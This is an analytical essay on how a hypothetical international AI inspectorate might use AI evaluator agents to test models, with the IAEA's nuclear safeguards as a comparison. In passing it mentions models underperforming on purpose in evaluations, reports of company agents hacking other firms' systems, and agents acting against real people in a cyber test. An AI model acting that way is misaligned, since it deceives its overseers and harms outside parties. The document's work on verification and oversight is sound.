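# Human Inspectors and Responsibility for Findings When AI Agents Run Model Evaluations

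## What it would mean for AI agents to test models for an inspectorate

An AI inspectorate would be an international body that checks whether states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). No such body exists, but researchers have proposed several, drawing on arms control, where inspectors have visited military bases and nuclear plants for decades. Much of an inspectorate's work would be testing AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, to learn what they can do. AI systems can now run many such tests themselves. If an inspectorate used them, governments might one day accuse another government based on a result produced by an AI system. That raises the questions of which tasks human inspectors must keep and who is responsible when the result is wrong.

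### One test, from task to score

A model evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities or behaviour under set conditions. In a hypothetical case, an agreement forbids states from releasing a model that can break into a protected computer without help. The tester sets up a practice computer with no internet connection and hides a random string of characters in a locked part of it. The tester then gives the model a command line and an instruction to find the string. The model issues commands one at a time and receives a reply to each, until it submits an answer or an hour has passed. A scoring program records a pass if the answer matches the hidden string and a fail if it doesn't. Because a model rarely does exactly the same thing twice, the tester repeats the run, say twenty times, and gets a score such as seven passes out of twenty.

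The transcript is the full record of the runs, with every message, command and reply. Testers need it because a score can mislead in both directions. A model that passes may have found the string in a file that the tester forgot to delete, which shows nothing about its ability to break in. Failure may mean that the model lost its connection halfway or underperformed on purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists deliberate underperformance, whether caused by the developer or the model itself, among the reasons evaluations could not yet give rival states strong guarantees.

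An evaluator agent is an AI system that does a tester's job with little step-by-step human direction. It might be told only to find out whether a certain model can break into a protected computer. It would then write the tasks, set up the practice computers, run and score the trials, and use the results to decide what to try next. An ordinary test script runs the same fixed list of tests regardless of the results. If the model fails at the final stage of a break-in, an evaluator agent can give it a better tool and start again, much as a human tester would.

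Even a flawless evaluation gives an inspectorate only part of what it needs to know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, separates the claims that need checking. The state must have built and run the models it declared, those models must have the required properties, and there must be no large undeclared project, either in hidden data centres or in unreported hours at known ones. Evaluator agents help check the properties of declared models. If a state hands over a weaker model than the one it uses, even accurate test results will describe the wrong model. To detect this, Scher and Thiergart propose taking a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, during the test and comparing it with a fingerprint of the model in use.

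### From a score to a decision about a state

A raw result, such as seven passes out of twenty, becomes an anomaly when a machine or a person flags it as unexpected. A scanner, a program (often a language model) that searches transcripts for specified events, might flag that two of the seven passes came suspiciously fast. An inspector might notice that the state had declared the model lacked the tested ability. At this stage, nobody has judged what the anomaly means. The cause could be a leftover file, a better test than the state's own, or a false declaration.

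A finding is a statement of fact that the inspectorate formally issues under a named official's authority. In the invented case, it might state that the declared model broke into a protected computer in five of eighteen valid trials, under stated conditions, and that the state's declaration was wrong. The official adopts the finding by signing it and becomes answerable for it. A political body, such as a board of states, decides separately whether the state has broken the agreement, in a non-compliance decision. The nearest analogy is nuclear safeguards, where the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report and a board of member states judges compliance.

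Evaluation scores and transcripts describe a model, so they are not enough on their own to find a government non-compliant. Baker and colleagues point out that someone must also work out whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation, and whether a company acted with its government's backing. They suggest that reporting duties could help. A government can be expected to notice a breach on its own territory sooner than foreign inspectors do, so failing to report it would count against that government.

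Baker and colleagues list responses to evidence that stays ambiguous, from least to most burdensome: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in a narrow area, a temporary pause of computing clusters, and partial penalties. A pause at a large data centre is expensive, so a state could suffer real harm from an anomaly that never becomes a finding and that nobody has signed.

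People may be involved at five points in this chain. Before any run, someone chooses the tests and so decides what will count as a break-in. After the runs, someone reviews the anomalies and decides which to drop, although this person may never see what the scanner missed. Someone then signs the finding, and someone defends it before the board, where delegates will ask how the inspectorate knows it is true. Finally, someone answers the state whose compliance is in question when its experts demand a new run or offer an innocent explanation. An inspectorate could put people who know the case well at all five points, but even if it only had a person sign, its officials could truthfully say that a human had approved every finding.

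### What exists in December 2026

National bodies currently do the official testing of AI models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes the government AI safety institutes as public auditors, citing the British and American institutes' joint evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. An international network of institutes has also held three joint exercises to align its methods. In the most recent, participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber abilities, focusing more on how to run such tests than on the scores. The agents did not run the tests themselves. Under a treaty, the institutes would probably have to recognise each other's results, which no treaty yet requires.

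Governments and companies have made promises related to testing, but none creates an inspectorate. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading American technology companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since committed to hiring the auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors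 to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). A committee of each company's board reviews progress. If one of these auditors found an anomaly, there would be no process for turning it into a finding against a state.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed something wider, a "Manchester Compact" that he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

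In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports his view that it was too late to ask for a pause but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help. The plan covers common testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). A month later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Of all these, the convention comes closest to an inspectorate, but it is still a proposal. The British text does not specify whether the independent experts would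 test models themselves, read the developers' own results, or direct machines that do the testing.

### Who would do the testing

Researchers have studied that question in more detail, and most of their proposals have to deal with a conflict between thorough testing and security. Some tests need only the access of an ordinary user, who types a request and reads the reply. Others require the tester to examine a model's inner workings or train it further, since extra training may bring out abilities that simple questions miss. Those tests require access to the model's weights, which are what a rival state would most like to steal.

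Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of tester. The simplest is a hard-coded test, which is software that follows steps specified in advance. It can return only a pass or fail, so almost nothing leaks, but its programmers must foresee a great deal, including how a state might disguise what it is doing. Human auditors can design new tests as they learn, but each intermediate result they receive leaks some confidential information. An inspectorate could limit how much they see or, at the extreme, physically isolate auditors who volunteer for it. AI auditors, or evaluator agents, would adapt their tests as people do, and the inspectorate could wipe their memories afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough, and they expected logistical and cybersecurity problems.

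The confidentiality of an automated test depends on the machine it runs on. One option is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips. The inspectorate encrypts its test questions, the state encrypts its model, and they release both only to a single program, which each side has read beforehand, on specified hardware. The chip runs the program without showing either side the other's secrets, and attaches a digital signature that proves where the result came from. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break current versions, and Scher and Thiergart were unsure whether existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

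Scher and Thiergart's case for a machine tester is as much about trust as about secrecy. A thorough evaluation may require repeated experiments on a model and direct access to its weights, and few governments would let a rival's employees do that. Two rival governments might instead build an "evaluations bot" together, each satisfying itself that the bot does its job and nothing more. The bot would work through the sensitive material and release only a harmless final result. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart guessed that such AI-run checking was one to four years away. They warned that a model capable enough for the work might not be trustworthy, and that it would need to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model abandon its rules. The concern about trust has grown stronger since then, because by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their own agents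 had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times.

This kind of secrecy makes it harder for the official who signs a finding to check it. If the bot releases only a verdict, the official can't tell whether a pass came from a real break-in or a leftover file. If the inspectorate wipes the transcript along with the agent's memory, nobody can review it when the accused state objects. Baker and colleagues treat the amount of intermediate information that auditors receive as adjustable, from a single yes or no to unlimited detail. Their concern is confidentiality, but the amount of information also determines how much a human reviewer can check. One compromise would be to store transcripts securely and let a few inspectors read them under agreed conditions, though this would bring back some of the risk of leaks that the bot was meant to remove.

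One draft treaty to limit the size of AI training runs would have human officials from a proposed agency test models at the agency's own facilities or at computing clusters it monitors. Member states might learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results, but no state would gain access to a model it had not trained unless the owner agreed. Secrecy would depend on the loyalty of the staff and the security of the buildings, as it does at the IAEA, whose statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. The tests would mainly help the agency decide whether to revise the treaty's thresholds, which is a less adversarial use than proving a breach.

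*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that a slowdown in AI development need not wait for tools that could keep secrets safe from a hostile state, which may need years of research. Its Whole-Lab Inspection plan would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access and permission to read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Companies already keep most of these records. Their secrets already leak through spies, cyberattacks and staff who change jobs, so on this view mutual inspection would give away little extra.

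That last step is the weakest. Spies may steal a good deal, but a standing right to read a rival's code would give much greater access, and the commentary includes no estimate of how much leaks today. The 2024 study *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes more limited access for inspectors, enough to confirm that no unauthorised training run is under way but not to see what the computers are doing.

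Under Whole-Lab Inspection, inspectors might also direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search company data for possible violations for a person to review. Inspectors would then again rely on agents similar to evaluator agents to select the evidence they see. If the agents belonged to the company under inspection, its own product would be searching for its violations. The plan's main advantage is that inspections could begin sooner. Baker and colleagues see the same advantage in interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need little new technology, but they caution that the effectiveness of these methods depends on how many accomplices the violators have and how disloyal those accomplices are.

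Someone must employ the testers, whoever they are, and arms control offers an analogy. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, and in about half of those in agreements with more parties. International bodies accounted for 21% of all mechanisms but for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which are triggered by a suspicion. These figures suggest a pattern but don't establish one, because they come from a short online research project and include only 13 challenge verifications.

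Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin with bilateral oversight of AI companies and lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate over the longer term. Baker and colleagues give reasons for both steps. A third party takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major power, but states may be more willing to trust it not to steal information or tamper with equipment. If AI followed the arms-control pattern, an inspectorate would handle a large share of the disputed cases, where a state is already under suspicion and an error by an evaluator agent would do the most damage.

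## How the IAEA divides work between instruments and inspectors

The IAEA has relied on cameras, seals and sensors for decades, but people still draw its conclusions. An inspectorate that used evaluator agents would face a similar division of work, though any lesson for AI from the IAEA's practice is an analogy.

The IAEA needs instruments because it has few inspectors and many sites. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to its summary of that year's results. Around 280 inspectors spent about 14,600 days in the field in 2021, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022). Divided evenly among 1,300 sites, that would be about 11 inspector-days per site. Inspectors travel in teams of two to ten, so they would spend fewer calendar days at each site.

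### From a state's declaration to the Board

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a 1972 text known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons by treaty. Under it, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material for each "material balance area", such as a fuel plant or a store, where it can measure what goes in and out. It reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month, and a full balance within 30 days of each stocktaking. The state is responsible for these figures, and the IAEA must verify them with its own measurements.

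Suppose a fuel plant starts a period with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 190. Its books should show 510 kilograms. If the stocktaking finds 508, the missing 2 kilograms are "material unaccounted for", a term that does not imply theft. If the measurements could be off by 3 kilograms, error may explain the difference, although it could also hide a small theft. If they could be off by only half a kilogram, the operator has to explain the difference. For this reason, the model agreement requires the Agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount.

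The agreement makes accounting the primary measure and complements it with containment, which the Agency checks with seals, and surveillance, which it carries out with cameras. The traditional seal is a loop of wire closed by a metal cap with unique markings inside. An inspector cuts it off and takes it to headquarters in Vienna for checking, but can check a newer type on the spot by comparing photographs. The Agency also has systems that measure radiation, temperature or pressure when no inspector is present. They record the data on a computer inside a cabinet designed to reveal tampering, and some send it straight to the Agency. The Agency's technical staff are responsible for whether the equipment works, and inspectors have the right to check the calibration of instruments at the site.

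Someone must then compare the recordings with the declaration. If a camera shows a cask leaving the hall on 4 March, the operator's records should show the same. Traditionally, the inspector who reviewed the footage was responsible for reviewing it properly.

On a visit, inspectors read the operator's accounts, check seals and cameras, count or measure material, and sometimes wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth to collect dust for analysis. They may not operate the facility or give orders to its staff, so they must ask the operator if they need something moved. The state may send its own people along. The Agency must first give the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications and nationality, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. A coordinating inspector divides the writing of the inspection report among the team.

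Inspectors interpret a country's results together with analysts and other specialists in a state evaluation group. The group compares the country's declarations with inspection results, laboratory analyses, satellite images and trade information. It considers the country's nuclear activities as a whole, an approach the IAEA (2014) calls the State-level concept. Committees drawn from several parts of the organisation review the group's reports, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Each year the deputy director general for safeguards also appoints separate teams to check the evaluations of selected states. The deputy director general approves each state's inspection plan after several levels of managers have reviewed it.

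The Director General reports the results to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, and is accountable to the Board for those results. This is usually routine. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), the staff asked the Board only to take note of the report and authorise the release of a public statement. Sometimes the Agency declines to draw a conclusion. For 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had an old form of agreement for countries with little nuclear material, which suspends both their duty to make a first full report and the Agency's right to carry out checks. The Agency no longer draws a conclusion about these states, though it could have assumed that countries with so little material had nothing to hide.

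The Board makes any decision on non-compliance. It can also find that the Agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, without concluding that material has gone to weapons.

### What a camera gap or a broken seal means

In a hypothetical case, a reactor's storage pond holds 1,200 used fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that heat the reactor. An Agency camera covers the pond, and a radiation sensor covers the only door wide enough for a transport cask. One night the camera stops recording and stays off for 40 hours.

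Because the camera sends its data to Vienna, Agency staff notice the failure early. They examine data from the sensor at the door, which recorded no fuel passing. They also ask the state what happened, and the operator's log shows a power cut. Both records suggest an innocent cause, but neither proves it, since the log belongs to the party under inspection and the sensor may have failed too.

Inspectors then go to the site. The model agreement requires a week's notice for a routine visit to an ordinary reactor, although the Agency may make some routine visits unannounced. The inspectors check the camera and its seal for tampering and read the operator's records. Then they stand on a bridge over the pond and check the fuel. One identifies assemblies through a special camera while another compares them with the declared list. They also use a viewer that intensifies the Cherenkov glow, a faint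 blue light that used fuel gives off in water and an inert dummy would not.

If all 1,200 assemblies are there, the Agency has restored its "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of where the material has been, and it records the gap as an equipment failure. If the inspectors find 1,199, they first look for an ordinary cause, such as an assembly in the wrong position or a shipment recorded late. They may ask the operator to move fuel for a closer look. If the assembly is still missing, the evaluation group and senior managers consider a possible diversion. The Agency may also seek a special inspection, which can include places that routine inspectors do not enter.

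A power cut stops a camera whether or not anybody has moved fuel, so the failure alone is weak evidence of what happened while the camera was off. Equipment will also fail in honest states. The IAEA put the reliability of its digital surveillance, sensors and electronic seals above 99.9% in the year to June 2025, calculated from failures per use, which still allows up to one failure in every 1,000 uses. But a state that wanted to remove fuel would have good reason to arrange a power cut. The IAEA therefore treats a gap in surveillance as a reason to count the fuel in the pond again, because it can no longer rely on its last count.

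A broken seal can be harder to resolve. Inspectors examine the wire and the cap and ask who had access and whether an accident could explain the damage. If the seal closed a container that they can open or measure from outside, they check the contents. That may be impossible for a closed container under water. Whether a broken seal remains a minor anomaly may therefore depend less on the seal than on whether inspectors can check what it closed. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), a list of priorities for which it seeks outside support, includes the ability to measure nuclear material in closed containers in fuel ponds and better records of how staff follow up and resolve anomalies.

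Some gaps last much longer than 40 hours. By 2026 the Agency had been unable for nearly a year to verify enriched uranium that Iran had declared, according to a Board document (IAEA, 2026). Dawn reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister replied that the gap followed American and Israeli attacks on the sites.

Paragraph 90 of the model agreement requires the Agency to inform the state of the results of inspections, at agreed intervals, and of the conclusions it has drawn from its work in the country. The Agency must give these conclusions mainly in a statement for each material balance area, as soon as possible after it has verified a stocktaking and calculated the balance. In the invented case, the results would be that the camera recorded nothing for 40 hours and that inspectors counted 1,200 assemblies. The conclusion would be the amount of material unaccounted for, presumably none.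 Because the results and conclusions are separate, a state can accept the count and dispute the conclusion. But paragraph 90 does not require the Agency to explain how it reviewed its data, so the Agency can report both without saying whether a person or a program chose the images that an inspector watched.

### Machine learning in the review of footage

Programs now choose some of those images. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised image analysis by deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It reported a substantial cut in inspectors' review time. The Agency also uses machine learning to collect news, scientific papers and other public information, which an analyst then validates. Its safeguards department has an offline chatbot, mainly for administrative work.

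The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built a surveillance tool for Euratom, whose inspectors check nuclear sites in the EU alongside the IAEA's. The tool marks the periods in which relevant activity may have taken place. In one six-month period, it reduced the number of events for close manual review from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026).

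The Joint Research Centre also claims that the tool still spots "everything that matters". As evidence, it cites a long period of testing and validation with the inspectors, after quick initial training on limited data. That procedure is sensible, but the article doesn't give the miss rate, which is the share of relevant events that the tool discards, or the number of discarded events that inspectors watched to check it. The 98% figure doesn't show that the miss rate is low, because a program that discarded events at random could achieve the same cut and would miss nearly everything.

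*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool is trained. The team included IAEA and Euratom staff as well as Joint Research Centre scientists. No ready-made model recognises the objects that matter in safeguards, and those objects differ from one plant to the next, so the developers train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest within its view. A general vision model, already trained on other images, turns each picture into a numerical description, and a much smaller program learns to sort the descriptions into two classes. Because labelling thousands of images by hand takes a long time, the system uses active learning, in which the software selects the images whose labels would improve the model most, and label propagation, which extends a person's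 label to similar images.

This design gives inspectors more influence than a finished product would. They know the site, and the model learns from their labels what counts as relevant. It also means that they make some of their judgements much earlier. For example, an inspector who defines the area of interest around a crane has already decided that movement at the far wall will not be flagged, and a colleague who reviews 11 events months later may not know about that decision. With one model for each camera and area, the inspectorate also has to track the errors of a great many small models, and a good result for one is little evidence that its neighbour works well.

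Casado-Coscolla and colleagues also report on a validation campaign at the inspectorates. Any such campaign has to use existing footage, which shows almost entirely routine work and may not include a real diversion, because diversions are so rare. The tool may still catch one, since someone stealing fuel would probably have to move a cask or run a crane, and the models learn to spot such movements in ordinary operations. But inspectors can test the tool thoroughly on normal activity and hardly at all on a deliberate attempt to fool it.

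### Whether filtering already shapes conclusions

In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI with its staff. According to its summary of the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, AI was already helping to sort public information and review footage, but it "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The summary also mentions the need for human control of safeguards processes, findings and conclusions. These statements are not binding, and a disclaimer attributes the views to the participants, but the Agency planned to use the workshop's insights in its internal policies on AI.

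There are two reasons for the word "cannot". The first is that the technology of early 2025 had faults, which the summary lists, such as invented answers and confusion between correlation and cause. This reason weakens as models improve. The second is that a person must be able to answer for a conclusion about a state, however good the models become.

A limit on recommending conclusions also doesn't cover the earlier steps. For most states, the Agency concludes each year that it found no sign of declared material leaving peaceful use. This conclusion rests partly on what reviewers looked for and did not see. In the Joint Research Centre's example, inspectors closely reviewed 11 events and relied on the program's judgement for the other 689. If one of those 689 showed an undeclared cask, it would not reach the inspection report or the evaluation group, and the conclusion would be wrong even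 if everyone in the chain worked carefully.

So machine filtering can already shape conclusions, even though no machine recommends them. Its influence depends on what other evidence there is. A missed event matters less at an open pond, because inspectors later count the fuel. The IAEA's approach at the central store for used fuel near Chornobyl relies on unattended monitoring with remote transmission, and its draft plan for a new fuel plant in Japan relies on it extensively. A filtering error would do more harm at such sites, where recordings carry more weight, whatever software inspectors use there.

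Human reviewers who watch thousands of hours of almost unchanging footage also miss things. The Joint Research Centre does not compare their performance with the tool's, and the tool may well do better on average. But an inspector can explain a miss by saying what she watched and why she dismissed it. To explain why the tool discarded an event, the inspectorate needs the old footage, the version of the model and the area that someone marked out months before.

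The Agency's 2026 priorities include a highly automated system for processing instrument data, and software to help analysts notice significant changes in a state's nuclear activities that may call for a new inspection plan. Such software would influence where inspectors go as well as what they watch. The same worry is part of the dispute over the Agency's use of software from the American company Palantir in its work on Iran.

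### Where the analogy with AI holds and fails

An AI inspectorate could adopt much of this division of work. In safeguards, a flag from an instrument starts an inquiry, and several people with different duties examine it before any government is accused. A scanner's flag on a transcript could likewise lead to a request for clarification, a second test and a group evaluation before anyone signed a finding. States may refuse a named inspector, and they might also want to approve each version of an evaluator agent. The model agreement already addresses abuse of the right to refuse inspectors by sending repeated refusals to the Board.

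The Agency's laboratory replaces the origin of each dust sample with a code and sends most samples to outside laboratories, so the analysts do not know where the dust came from. An inspectorate could likewise hide from its evaluator agents which state supplied a model, and give the same model to several agents from different developers. Hiding the origin would be less effective for models than for dust, because a model's answers may reveal who made it.

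The analogy fails because a model's score depends on how it is tested. Two competent laboratories that weigh the same uranium sample should agree within known limits, but a model's score varies with the instructions, the tools, the time allowed and the tester's skill. In the earlier invented case, the model broke into a computer in five of eighteen valid trials. Allowing only for chance, its true success rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 50%. An inspectorate could print that range beside the score, as the IAEA prints its limits of accuracy. But the range would not include the effect of a better tool. Another tester could supply one and see the model succeed in fifteen of eighteen trials, and both results could be correct.

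Model evaluators also have no equivalent of the state's account books. The IAEA can subtract the uranium it finds from the amount the state's records predict, because uranium does not vanish or multiply in a store. Stolen fuel therefore shows up as a shortfall, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so no stocktaking would detect the theft. Unlike uranium, a model can also underperform on purpose.

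These differences matter most after a failure. When a camera breaks, the inspector can check independently by going to the pond and counting. When an inspectorate doubts an evaluator agent's result, the obvious remedy is to rerun the test, but unless people can do that themselves, the second result will come from the same kind of instrument as the first.

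## Choosing the tests and defining a breach

A model's score depends on the tester's choices, so an inspectorate would have to make those choices before any evaluator agent runs. It would need to decide what the treaty clause means, which behaviour to test as a stand-in for it, what result counts against a state, what the agent may do, and which departures from the plan require a report. The clause and plan below are invented, but they draw on real testing practices that nobody has yet applied to a treaty.

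Current guidance covers only part of this. In early 2026, the network of government institutes behind the three joint exercises agreed that evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The network, called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published more detailed advice in July, *Best Practice* (2026), but it does not cover tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results.

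### One clause turned into a test plan

Suppose the agreement bans the release of any model that can, unaided, break into a protected computer. "Unaided" might mean only that nobody helps the model after the first instruction, or it might also mean that the model uses no ready-made hacking software, since a person wrote it. Only the first reading would ban the release of a model that needs such software to break in. "Protected" might include an old home computer, or only a company server with the latest updates.

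"Can" is the hardest word to define, because a tester may measure either a model's best performance, with good tools and carefully chosen instructions, or its performance in ordinary use. For UK AISI, the choice depends on the objective. A ban on an ability favours measuring best performance, because an attacker would also look for the best tools.

The number of tries allowed also affects the result. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain kind of computer on each try, its average success rate is 10%, but it will breach about 65% of such computers if one success in ten tries counts as a breach. Mixed results like this are common. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model solved 45 of 79 hacking puzzles on some attempts but not others. A real attacker can usually try again, so the invented plan allows ten tries.

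The parties also need to agree on a limit. They might ban any model that would beat at least 20% of protected computers of the agreed type. Statistics can't show that 20% is a better limit than 5%. A country with poorly defended hospitals may want a low limit, and one with a leading AI company may want a high one.

Once the parties have set the limit, the decision rule is mostly arithmetic. The evaluator agent sets up 100 different practice computers and counts how many the model beats. A model exactly at the 20% limit would beat 20 on average. By chance, it would beat 29 or more in about 2% of tests, and 11 or fewer in about 1%. If the model beats 29 or more, the plan allows the inspectorate to issue a finding that it has the banned ability. If the model beats 11 or fewer, the inspectorate reports that it scored below the limit. A score in between is inconclusive and leads to more tests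 or questions to the state. The earlier result of five passes in eighteen trials would also be inconclusive, because the plausible range for the model's success rate, roughly 10% to 50%, includes 20%.

Researchers already use rules of this kind. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) credits an AI research agent with an improvement only if the low end of the improvement's plausible range clears a minimum the testers registered beforehand. Unresolved checks make the result inconclusive.

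The line at 29 protects states from false accusations, but it misses some violations. A model that would beat 30% of computers, well over the limit, would reach 29 in only about 62% of tests. Moving the line to 25 would catch that model about 89% of the time, but would also flag a model exactly at the limit about 13% of the time. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues for registering such thresholds in advance because doing so exposes the trade-off between false alarms and misses, and because adjusting a threshold after seeing the results biases them.

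The table sorts the choices in the invented plan. Legal choices determine what the states promised, technical choices affect how accurately the test measures it, and political choices involve weighing one party's interests against another's.

| Choice | Setting in the invented plan | Kind | What an agent could draft | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "unaided" | No human help after the first instruction; public tools allowed | Legal | Alternative wordings and the models each would cover | The parties |
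| Meaning of "protected" | Current updates, no leaked passwords | Legal | Sample configurations | The parties |
| Meaning of "can" | Best performance, ten tries per computer | Legal | Estimates of how each reading changes scores | The parties |
| Limit | 20% of computers | Political | Scores of existing models | The parties |
| Risk of a false finding | About 2% for a model at the limit | Political | Error rates for other lines | The parties |
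| Line for a finding | 29 of 100 | Technical | The calculation | An inspectorate statistician |
| Practice computers | 100 new ones | Technical | The computers and their checks | Inspectors, after trying a sample |
| Limits on the agents | No internet access; no changes during the final test | Technical and political | A list of risks and controls | The inspectorate and the host state |
| Departures to report | Every restart, exclusion and change | Legal | The log | The official who will sign |

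An agent could draft every row, but only the parties, or people with a mandate from them, may adopt a choice that changes which models the ban covers. Some of those choices look technical. The time limit is one example, because a model might fail with one hour per computer and succeed with ten. The parties could agree on a method instead of a number, and let the agent raise the time limit until the scores stop improving. Seah and colleagues recommend something similar for limits on how much text a model may process. In their exercise, doubling that limit brought almost no extra successes, though they warn that the result may differ for more capable models.

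### Registering the plan and reporting departures

Researchers in many fields register a plan before they collect data, so that they can't adjust the method to suit the result. The International Network calls this best practice for AI tests. In its version, evaluators review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model.

The wording of a registered rule needs as much care as its numbers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited published claims about language models that had been shrunk to save memory. The plan set a margin of two percentage points but added an ambiguous phrase about using a claim's own margin if it stated one. The researchers read this as allowing a different margin for each claim, which raised the number of claims below their threshold from 1 of 12 to 5. A further ruling lowered the number to 4,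 and that count was public for ten days. The researchers then realised that none of the claims had stated a margin, and corrected the count to 1 of 11 in a dated amendment. In an inspection of states, the same error would have left three governments falsely accused for ten days.

Even innocent departures from a plan weaken a result. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a comparison of two ways for a language model to answer questions from documents, discloses that one run began 77 minutes before registration and concedes that this weakens its claim to have planned everything in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes a question about which departures the plan allows and which the testers recorded.

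An inspectorate would have to be especially strict about reruns. In the invented plan, a model at the limit has a 2% chance of reaching 29. If an agent ran the whole test ten times and kept the best result, the chance would rise to about 18%, so the inspectorate must report tests that crashed or were stopped. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* handles this by giving the testers a fixed allowance for error, and every test uses up part of it once it starts, even if it never finishes.

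Publishing the whole plan would create another problem, because a state could train its model to fail the published tasks. The inspectorate could instead publish the definitions and the decision rule, keep the practice computers secret, and give the parties a digital fingerprint of those computers. After the test, anyone with access could check that the tasks matched the fingerprint.

The plan must also specify what the agents may do. An evaluator agent can legitimately improve a model's score by adjusting the model's instructions and tools. But if it does so using the final test tasks, the score may reflect quirks of those tasks. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of tasks for adjustment and keeping 20–30% for the final test. To have 100 computers in the final test, the inspectorate would need about 330 to 500 in total.

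The model under test needs limits too. UK AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test because an attacker would have it. After the agents acted against real people, it introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring, which it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If an inspectorate cuts internet access, its test becomes safer but less realistic, and a state could later argue that the score understates or misrepresents what the model does in the world.

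### What the joint exercises learned about settling methods first

The third joint exercise offers the best evidence of how hard this preparation is, although its participants were cooperating and no government was being accused. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, participants found that they disagreed about what some tasks meant, including whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Annotators sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing early on pass and fail criteria for ambiguous tasks.

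The organisers also had to rewrite the instructions for the language models that judged the runs. The first version listed only ways to fail, and some successful outcomes triggered a failure flag. Even with the final instructions, one judge model disagreed with human annotators in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Some of the disagreement came from runs in which the agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. The written criteria counted partial execution as a failure, but some judge models passed these runs. An inspectorate that registered a clear rule would still need to check how its scoring program applied it.

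In the cyber part, which UK AISI led, one puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In a treaty test, such a mistake could make a dangerous model look safe. Seah and colleagues suggest that evaluators consider excluding tasks on which agents repeatedly fail because of such faults. An inspectorate would need to write its exclusion rule before testing, since by the end everyone would know whether dropping a task helped or hurt the accused state.

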